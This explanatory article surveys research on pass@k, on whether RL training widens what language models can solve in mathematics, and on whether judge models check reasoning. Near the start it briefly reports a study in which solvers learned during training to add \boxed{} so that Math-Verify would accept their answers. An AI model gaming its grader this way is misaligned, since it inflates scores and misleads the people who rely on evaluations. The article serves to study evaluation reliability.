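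Evaluators can look for such problems by testing the grader before they use it. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested their judge model, gpt-oss-20b, on 473 cases built from three benchmarks. There were 197 correct answers, some with altered notation, extra punctuation or leading zeros, and 276 wrong or empty ones, including whole numbers that were off by one. The judge accepted all the correct answers and three empty ones. The evaluation software already marked empty answers wrong without using the judge.

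They also compared the judge with simple rules on real answers to multiple-choice science questions. The rules could match 72 of the 105 answers to one of the options, and the judge agreed with the rules on all 72. The other 33 were free-form answers, for which a judge is most useful and hardest to check.

An error-free test on a few hundred cases is reassuring for accuracy but less so for pass@k. The judge made no mistakes on the 176 non-empty wrong answers. Even if these were a fair sample of real mistakes, a judge that accepts 1.7% of wrong answers would do as well about one time in twenty. With independent errors, that judge would give a solver credit at k = 64 for about two-thirds of the problems the solver can never solve. To rule this out, an evaluator needs to test the judge on thousands of wrong answers or recheck problems where only one or two samples passed.

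Constructed cases also cannot cover every way a real solution goes wrong, so some groups add human checks. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to grade long proofs and sets out a procedure for testing the judge on 600 of them. The sample deliberately includes many proofs that the judge graded differently on repeated readings. Mathematicians label the proofs without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model wrote each proof, and a second mathematician independently labels 180 of them. Because the procedure records each proof's chance of being selected, the researchers can still estimate error rates for the whole set.

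Xin recommends that evaluators publish the grader's name, version and extraction settings along with the score. Gupta and Joshi also ask for false acceptance and false rejection rates measured on the solver's own outputs, before and after training. This matters because a solver can adapt to its grader. They cite a 2025 study in which solvers learned during training to add \boxed{} so that Math-Verify would accept their answers. Such a solver can score higher than its base model under the same grader partly because it has learned to format its answers for that grader.

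## Do RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models?

Reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of language models in mathematics, often by a wide margin, but researchers disagree about why. Training may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Results from 2025 supported the second explanation when measured with standard pass@k, but the first when measured with a verified pass@k.

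RL training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. For each training problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a rule-based grader gives a reward of 1 to those with the correct final answer and 0 to the others. GRPO, the method used to train most of the models in this dispute, then computes each solution's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. GRPO can therefore reward a new kind of solution only after the model has happened to write one.

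### Base models catch up at large k

The dispute took shape in April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The RL-trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had trained them with GRPO on problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The comparison also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models with strong results on AIME. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC23 (from an American school competition), AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

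The base and RL-trained models were given the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings: a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model initially led by nearly 30 points, but the base model still overtook it.

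A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems in 2% of its samples. After training, the model solves six of them in half of its samples and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 30%, but its pass@k can never exceed 60%. The base model's pass@k exceeds 60% at about 46 samples and reaches 99.4% at 256.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL training sharpens abilities the base model already has and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

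They also tested whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions, using perplexity. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model gives a text a high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more likely solutions. Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model samples once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

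RL-trained models sometimes outscored the base model at large k. In a controlled comparison of six RL algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, three of the six outscored the base model. Longer training reduced the range of problems solved. Between 150 and 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, further below the base model's 67.2%.

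Pass@k can show when training has extended a model's ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it scored above its base model at every k.

### How much guessing could explain

AIME shows how far lucky guesses could raise a score at large k, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picks a number at random is right 0.1% of the time. Over 1,024 picks, the chance of at least one hit is

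1 − 0.999^1,024 = 64%,

so on a 30-problem exam the guesser would get credit for about 19 problems without reading any of them. At k = 128 the figure is 12%, or between three and four problems.

Models do not guess uniformly across the possible answers. The wording of a problem often narrows the range. One AIME 2024 problem asks how many residents of a town own four things, and only 195 residents own the first of them. The answer must therefore be between 0 and 195, and someone guessing at random from those 196 numbers has a 99.5% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. On other problems, common mistakes lead to the same few wrong answers, and further samples only repeat them. A model may also have seen the answer in its training data.

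This unevenness changes the baseline. If guesses are right 0.1% of the time on every problem, pass@1,024 is 64%. If they are right 0.2% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, the average is still 0.1%, but pass@1,024 is 44%.

Yue and colleagues tried to filter out problems whose answers a model can guess. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer each AIME 2024 problem many times without writing any reasoning. They removed problems that it got right only occasionally, in less than about 5% of samples, and kept those it often got right, assuming that these were easy. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, which suggests that lucky answers are a real concern. On the remaining 18, the base model still caught up with the RL-trained model at large k. But the filter doesn't catch right answers that follow flawed reasoning.

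Guessing probably helps the base model more than the trained one, because a model that gives more distinct answers has more chances of guessing correctly by luck. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 16 samples per AIME problem from a 4-billion-parameter base model and from its RL-trained version. The base model gave an average of 9.4 distinct final answers per problem, and the trained model gave 8.0.

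Yue and colleagues tested the reasoning directly by reading solutions by hand. For each problem that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its samples, they checked whether at least one of the solutions with the right answer was sound.

| Benchmark | Model | Rarely solved problems | With at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | RL-trained | 25 | 23 |
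| AIME 2024, filtered | Base | 7 (1 ambiguous) | 5 of the other 6 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | RL-trained | 6 | 4 |

The GSM8K result is fairly firm, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99.9% for 24 out of 25. But these are grade-school problems, and the dispute is about hard ones. On AIME, the interval is 36% to 99.6% for five out of six, and 22% to 96% for four out of six. The AIME check therefore shows that the base model sometimes reasons its way to a rare success, but not how often, or whether it does so more often than the trained model.

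The outcome of such a check also depends on how strict the reader is. The examples of correct reasoning that Yue and colleagues printed include a solution to the problem about the town. The method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. A reader checking whether the model understands the problem could reasonably accept this solution, while one who requires every line to be true would reject it.

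### Counting only approved reasoning

In June 2025 Wen and colleagues argued that the base model's success at large k came from the metric. They proposed CoT-Pass@k instead, the verified score described earlier, which counts a correct answer only if a judge model accepts its reasoning. They also tracked the share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge accepted.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues instructed it to go through each solution step by step, look for missing steps and errors of calculation, logic and concept, and finish with a yes or a no. It read each solution three times, and they reported the score under each of the three rules for combining the verdicts (any, majority and all). Researchers have since questioned whether this judge checks the reasoning.

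They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, for k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same pair on AIME 2024. On standard pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and in places passed it, which agreed with the earlier finding. But on CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It scored well even when all three verdicts had to be favourable.

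Wen and colleagues also read some of the base model's solutions themselves. One AIME 2024 problem asks for a bound on the square of one diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model's solution assumes that the rhombus must be a square, which would give 960. It then puts a corner at the wrong distance from the centre, which halves the result to 480, the correct answer. Two errors cancel here too, but this time the method is wrong.

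Another solution uses a wrong volume formula and miscopies several numbers, then skips the calculation and gives the correct answer, 104. That looks more like recall than luck, and the 2024 exam could have been in Qwen2.5's training data. Wen and colleagues give more weight to AIME 2025 because it was released too late to be in that data. The gap between the two models was also more pronounced on the 2025 exam.

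On the other three benchmarks, the trained model had no clear advantage. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model can solve most MATH-500 and AMC23 problems within a few tries, either because they are easy for it or because they were in its training data. They attribute the lack of improvement on Minerva to its many physics problems and free-form answers, since DAPO's training data consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. This explanation is plausible, but it also implies that the training should look best on tests like AIME, where the answers are whole numbers too.

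Wen and colleagues add a theorem to explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. It assumes that sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce the right answer, and that the model samples a large group of answers, some right and some wrong. Under those conditions, GRPO gives sound solutions a positive advantage on average and flawed ones a negative advantage.

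The theorem does not cover problems that the model never solves, because a group of wrong answers contains nothing to reward, so it is compatible with the view that training only sharpens existing ability. It also describes an average, and a flawed solution with the right answer still earns the full reward. In the paper's repeat of the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, yet after 180 steps the judge still found faults in a substantial fraction of those solutions. The share whose reasoning the judge approved did rise from the start, and CoT-Pass@k on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps.

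### What the two results leave open

The two sets of findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Yue and colleagues asked whether a base model ever reaches a hard answer by sound reasoning, and found cases where it does. Wen and colleagues asked how often a set of k samples contains such a solution. If a base model gets the right answer in 8 of 1,024 samples and only one of the 8 uses sound reasoning, its standard pass@128 is 66% and its verified pass@128 is 12.5%. Both scores are 100% at k = 1,024.

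When k equals n, CoT-Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one approved solution. A gap here means the trained model had approved solutions to some problems on which the base model had none. This is stronger evidence than a gap at k = 128, but each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

Even so, such a gap does not prove that the base model could not solve those problems. Failing 1,024 times in a row is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.29%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With a success rate of 0.2%, a model that draws eight samples per problem in each of 20 passes through the training set has a 27% chance of solving a given problem at least once, and GRPO can then reinforce the correct solution. The trained model would then seem to have gained an ability that the base model already had, but at a rate too low to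 be useful.

Strictly speaking, a language model may be able to solve any problem, since even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomically large k, as Yue and colleagues note. The practical question is whether training lets a model find solutions within a number of samples that someone might realistically draw. For that purpose, raising the success rate per sample from 0.01% to 5% matters as much as raising it from zero.

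The best evidence against the guessing objection is from programming, because a lucky program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues found that base models also catch up at large k in programming. In a range of 51 problem numbers from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained model solved 20. The two models had 19 solved problems in common, so four were solved only by the starting model and one only by the RL-trained model. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so it was not a pure base model.

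Results on Minerva do not clearly support either side. Yue and colleagues found that the base model led by about 9 points, while Wen and colleagues, who tested a different RL-trained model, found no gain from training even after checking the reasoning. Guessing is less likely to explain the base model's strength here, because answers that are not small whole numbers are harder to guess. But rule-based graders often reject correct free-form answers, and they could do so at different rates for base and trained models.

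Earlier results from other groups fit neither account neatly. Wen and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks. Its developers found new patterns of reasoning but also a loss of range as measured by pass@k. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, reported statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024. The gains persisted on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, which they took as a sign that the base model had been guessing.

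### Problems gained and problems lost

Later studies have looked at individual problems, because a single score can hide changes in both directions. If a base model solves 60 of 100 problems and the trained model solves 58, the trained model may have lost two problems and gained none, or lost twelve and gained ten. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not. It also separates three effects of training: keeping rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones.

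In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples. The model became able to solve some of these, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems.

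They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. With eight samples per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about 1/8, which already makes pass@256 effectively 100%. Further updates on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but they can make the model's solutions more alike. Most of the accuracy gain came early, and later training mainly reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

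Counts of newly solved problems include some that are due to chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 samples and a 72% chance of being solved in the next. Even without training, 20% of such problems would go from unsolved to solved between two tests, and another 20% would go from solved to unsolved.

In a second experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight samples were wrong. Standard GRPO would not update on these problems, but their version gives each wrong solution a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group. This makes the failed approaches less likely and so leaves more probability for others. On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's, a result that does not depend on singling out the base model's failures. Updating only on problems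 the model already solved tended to lower pass@256.

Their full method builds on this idea and concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It scored as follows at k = 256.

| Benchmark | Base model | Standard GRPO | Method of Chen, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

On OlympiadBench the new method matched the base model's 78.5%, and on Minerva it led by 0.2 points. The method is useful because it largely prevents training from narrowing the range of problems the model can solve. The only substantial evidence that it extends this range is from AIME 2025, where 10 points represent three problems. The grader there accepted a solution if any boxed expression matched the reference answer, so a solution with several boxed numbers had several chances to be marked correct.

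### Teaching the hardest problems first

Cai, Fang and colleagues report a larger gain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026). GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so they draw 256 samples per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. A stronger teacher model writes solutions to a few of these problems, and the model trains on these solutions before a round of GRPO. The researchers repeat the procedure three times.

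Across five models and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500), average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, the score rose from 26.7% to 45.6%. Ordinary RL training lowered the average by 0.5 points.

Each round used only 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions, but this still means the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every k. The curriculum result supports the narrower claim that a small number of teacher-written solutions, followed by RL training, can help a model solve more problems in 256 tries.

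The starting scores were also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues had chosen as a judge because it was a strong reasoner, solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 tries. Such a low score suggests that something other than mathematical ability limited it, such as a short token limit or trouble extracting the answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues don't state the temperature or the token limit. If the models were running out of tokens, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish their answers within the limit.

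The paper's problem counts suggest losses as well as gains. The starting models failed on 538 problems in total, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable, which leaves 312. The trained models failed on 350, so they must have lost 38 that the starting models could solve. The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper's figures do not always agree. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply that the starting model failed on 53 problems, but the reported count is 86.

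Results for ordinary RL training vary widely around the average. Pass@256 rose in seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The changes ranged from a loss of 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 to a gain of 24 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Because both gains and losses occur within one study, it is hard to defend a general claim that RL training extends or narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

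### Rewarding rare solutions

Training can also narrow the range of approaches a model uses, because common approaches receive most of the reward. If six correct solutions use one approach and one uses another, GRPO gives the first approach six times as much total credit. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) shifted credit towards the rarer approaches, which they identified by looking for typical phrases and symbols. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and tested it on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

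At k = 256, the new method solved 52.2% of the problems and plain GRPO solved 47.8%. They had 39 solved problems in common, while the new method alone solved another 8 and GRPO alone solved another 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur 39% of the time. The new method produced 12 correct samples across its 8 problems and GRPO produced 6 across its 4, so most of these problems had only one or two correct samples out of 256.

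At that level, lucky answers could account for all of them. Uniform guessing succeeds on 23% of AIME problems in 256 tries, so a guesser would get credit for 11 or 12 of the 51 problems that at least one of the two models failed to solve. The result across all problems is more convincing because the new method produced more correct samples than GRPO on 29 problems and fewer on 15. This is evidence of better accuracy on hard problems, but it does not show whether either model can solve anything that the base model cannot. Cao and colleagues, like the other groups that have tried to widen a model's range, counted final answers without checking the reasoning.

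### Newer models and borrowed tokens

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with newer models. They applied GRPO to the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3 and drew 512 samples for each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They used the same temperature and top-p as Yue and colleagues but a token limit of 8,192.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
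|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

The base models caught up again but did not pull clearly ahead. At k = 256, the difference is less than one problem for the smaller pair and about two problems for the larger pair.

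In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues forced the smaller base model to begin every solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Its pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL training. Since the word contains no mathematics, the result shows that a small change can bring out ability a base model already has.

The base model then wrote the solutions, but the trained model's first choice replaced the base model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain in pass@1. At k = 256, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

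The combination runs both models at every step, so it uses more compute per sample than either model alone. Its results suggest that RL training teaches useful choices, but that the similarity of the trained model's own solutions partly hides the value of those choices at large k. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that these choices open up reasoning the base model could never produce, since a limited number of samples cannot show everything a model can write.

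## Testing whether the judge model checks the reasoning

CoT-Pass@k can filter out lucky answers only if the judge model detects bad reasoning even when the final answer is right. In September 2026, Taşaltı and colleagues tested this by damaging correct solutions in controlled ways and comparing three judges' verdicts before and after. All three, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, approved solutions with a wrong number in the middle about as often as the originals. On newer solvers, CoT-Pass@k scores were also almost the same as standard pass@k scores.

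### Five versions of each solution

The solutions came from two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which reasoned at length before answering. The researchers used five benchmarks: the 30 problems of AIME 2026 in English, the same problems in Turkish and in Portuguese, 32 problems from the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad, and 166 problems from Portuguese national exams. For each model and benchmark, they randomly selected 72 solutions with the correct final answer, for a total of 720.

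They then made four altered copies of each solution. A program replaced or deleted text to make them, so they didn't have to trust a language model to write the errors. Every wrong number was close to the one it replaced, for example off by one or two, or with two digits swapped. The table shows all five versions of the solution to an invented problem, which is to find the number of seats in a hall with 12 rows of 8 seats and 5 rows of 6.

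| Version | Solution | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 × 8 = 96. 5 × 6 = 30. 96 + 30 = 126. Answer: 126 | Intact | Right |
| One number changed | 12 × 8 = 96. 5 × 6 = 31. 96 + 30 = 126. Answer: 126 | Damaged | Right |
| Last quarter cut | 12 × 8 = 96. 5 × 6 = 30. Answer: 126 | Damaged | Right |
| Final answer changed | 12 × 8 = 96. 5 × 6 = 30. 96 + 30 = 126. Answer: 128 | Intact | Wrong |
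| Wrong answer throughout | 12 × 8 = 96. 5 × 6 = 30. 96 + 30 = 128. Answer: 128 | Damaged | Wrong |

The changed number lay between 40% and 70% of the way through the solution, so a judge could not find it by reading only the beginning and the end. Changing a number or cutting the last quarter leaves the final answer right, so a judge that starts rejecting these versions must be reacting to the reasoning. Changing only the final answer leaves the reasoning sound, but the stated answer no longer matches it. Carrying the wrong answer through the whole solution removes that mismatch but adds more errors to the mathematics.

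CoT-Pass@k sends the judge only solutions whose answers match the reference answer. The two wrong-answer versions therefore help explain what a judge responds to, while the other two imitate the flaws the metric is supposed to catch.

The judges were DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the metric's original judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They received the original instructions, with two added lines for problems in Turkish or Portuguese. Each judge assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

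### What the judges approved

| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter cut | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's approval rate. The 95% confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 1.5 points in either direction for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, and larger than 5 points for the original judge. Larger changes to the number had no measurable effect either. Cutting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by 3 to 8 points, though part of that drop may be due to the visible break the cut leaves in the text.

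V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 can reject solutions, however. Their approval fell by 75 and 64 points, respectively, when only the last number was changed. Both judges approved solutions more often when the wrong answer was also carried through the reasoning than when only the last number was changed, Qwen3.6 by 20 points. A judge that followed the steps should not do this, because the extra edits make the mathematics worse and improve only the agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Each comparison uses two versions of the same solution, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002 for V4-Flash and far smaller for Qwen3.6).

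Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that this agreement is the main influence on the two judges' verdicts. It certainly mattered more than the number in the middle, but it cannot be the only influence, because a consistent wrong answer would then pass as easily as a right one. Restoring agreement recovered about a third of the approvals that Qwen3.6 had withdrawn and less than a tenth of those that V4-Flash had withdrawn. The judges presumably rejected the rest because the answer was wrong. A judge can detect this by solving the problem itself or by catching the one calculation where the wrong value first appears (96 + 30 = 128 in the example). Plausibility also seems to matter. Qwen3.6 approved 71% of the consistent wrong answers that were within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those that were more than twice the correct value.

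The original judge approved 71% of the solutions whose last line contradicted their working, and a smaller share of those with the wrong answer throughout. Agreement between the working and the final answer therefore did not raise its approval rate, and it rejected few solutions of any kind. It was also less consistent than the other judges. Among the clean solutions on which it gave three verdicts, the verdicts conflicted on 22%, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6. Taşaltı and colleagues did not study its explanations, so it may be responding to either the form of a solution or its content.

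Wen and colleagues argued that requiring three favourable verdicts would screen out mistaken approvals. Under that rule, V4-Flash approved 89% of the clean solutions and 90% of those with a changed number. The original judge approved 36% and 42%, so it rejected most solutions of both kinds, and the clean ones more often. One reason for the rejections is that 16.5% of this judge's readings ended without a verdict, which the rule counts as a rejection. The judge also approved more of the solutions with a quarter missing (67%) than of the complete ones.

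### Larger flaws and stronger judges

A changed number is a mild error. The program altered it in one place and left the later steps alone, so in the example the sum still uses the correct 30, and a reader could reasonably treat 5 × 6 = 31 as a slip. Nobody checked by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps. On four of the five benchmarks, the median solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, so some of the edits may have fallen in side calculations. The judges also missed edits on the Portuguese exams, where the median was 3,700 tokens, so length is not the main reason they missed them.

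Taşaltı and colleagues reply that a merely lenient judge would have no reason to prefer the consistent wrong answer. This argument applies to V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 but not to the original judge, which had no such preference. The original judge's approval of many solutions whose last line contradicted the rest is better evidence against it.

None of those judges was a leading lab's flagship model. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested several flagship models, using larger flaws. They started from correct solutions, mostly to GSM8K and MATH problems, and introduced one of four flaws while keeping the final answer. They deleted from the problem a fact the solution relied on, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument. Nine models graded the results from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing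 the flaw.

OpenAI's o1 detected 25% of the flaws and GPT-5 detected 52%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83%. All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. They detected most of the circular arguments but did poorly on missing steps. In a comparison on grade-school problems, 195 adults detected 74.5% of the flaws and were also close to chance on missing steps.

Even Claude Fable 5's error rate would inflate CoT-Pass@k at large k. A judge that approves 17% of flawed solutions has a 77% chance of approving at least one of eight flawed solutions, if its errors are independent.

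Sun and colleagues also traced part of the cause. For each of four open-weight models, they took flawed solutions that the model had approved and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of these solutions. In their explanations, the models often solved the problem first and then checked whether the answer matched, which may explain the rejections. A judge that works this way can reliably catch wrong answers, but CoT-Pass@k already excludes solutions that have them.

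Judges do react to errors under other conditions. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed. They showed GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini each solution up to that step and asked whether the step followed. The three models caught 83% to 95% of the bad steps but also flagged 10% to 30% of the good ones. When they read whole solutions, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the damaged solutions and 40% to 55% of the undamaged ones.

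These judges could therefore tell damaged solutions from sound ones, but they raised many false alarms. In CoT-Pass@k, a judge like this would reject about half of the sound solutions, while the judges in the September experiment rejected 2% to 10% of the clean ones. The question's wording may explain part of the difference, because a judge asked where the error is will tend to report one. The errors were also easier to see, since each affected a whole step and the solutions had a median of 13 steps.

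Finding the faulty step was harder than noticing that something was wrong. The models in Mittal and Arike's test correctly identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68% of cases. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given the reference solution. Judges also overrated incomplete solutions. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the models still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4.

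The best way to test a judge on flaws that solvers produce on their own is to compare it with human graders. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to competition problems. Of 117 solutions with the correct answer, the graders found 58 (49.6%) sound. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Typical faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples. The share of sound solutions would be higher on an exam like AIME, because these graders demanded rigorous arguments on hard problems. But the results show that reasoning models trained with rewards for correct answers still reach many of those answers by flawed arguments.

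Guo and colleagues also had a judge, Gemini-2.0-flash, check each step separately, which raised its F1 score for finding flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 is high only if the judge catches most flawed solutions and most of the solutions it flags are flawed.

### Why the gap closed for newer solvers

If a judge approves nearly every solution with the right answer, CoT-Pass@k is nearly equal to standard pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues measured how close the two scores are for ten solvers on the four competition benchmarks (122 problems). They took 64 samples per problem and used Qwen3.6 as the judge. The older solvers were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. The newer solvers, which had up to 9 billion parameters, were four Qwen3.5 models and two of Google's Gemma 4 models.

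| | Qwen2.5 solvers | Newer solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with the right answer | 7% | 38% |
| Share of those that the judge approved | 61.6% | 94.8% |
| Gap between the two scores at k = 1 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Gap between the two scores at k = 64 | 19.7 points | 4.1 points |

At k = 1, the gap is the share of all samples that have the right answer but fail the judge's check. For the older solvers this is 7% × 38.4%, or 2.7%, and for the newer ones 38% × 5.2%, or 2.0%. The gaps are similar because the older solvers had fewer right answers, but a larger share of those failed the check.

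At k = 64, every sample is picked, so a problem adds to the gap only if it has at least one correct sample and no approved one. On average, 24 of the 122 problems met this condition for each older solver, and 5 did for each newer one.

One approved sample is enough to keep a problem. Suppose a solver has 33 correct samples out of 64. If the judge had a 90% chance of rejecting each correct sample, independently of the others, it would still approve at least one 97% of the time. With only two correct samples, the chance would be 19%.

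The newer solvers typically had at least 33 correct samples on each problem they solved, while the older solvers usually had eight or fewer. Counting each solver-problem pair as one case, the judge rejected every correct sample in only 1 of the 287 cases with at least 33 correct samples, and in 80 of the 116 cases with eight or fewer.

The number of correct samples doesn't fully explain why the gap closed. Among problems with only one or two correct samples, the judge approved 23% of those from the older solvers and 66% of those from the newer ones. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because the gap was as large for Qwen2.5-32B as for Qwen2.5-7B. Another judge, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, gave almost the same gaps (19.9 and 4.4 points).

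Two explanations remain. The newer solvers may reason better and so rarely reach right answers through bad arguments, or their solutions may give a judge less to object to, whether or not they are sound. The comparison cannot show which is correct, because the two groups of solvers differ in many ways. The 94.8% approval rate is weak evidence for better reasoning, since the same judge overlooked wrong numbers in solutions by two of the newer models. Nobody has yet tested whether the gap also closes for much larger solvers.

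The judge's results on the older solvers are harder to explain if it only confirms answers. It rejected 38% of their solutions that had the right answer, and the three other judges that read the same solutions produced gaps within two points of its own. Something in those solutions led all four judges to reject them, but the experiment with altered numbers does not show what.

### The evidence for the original judge

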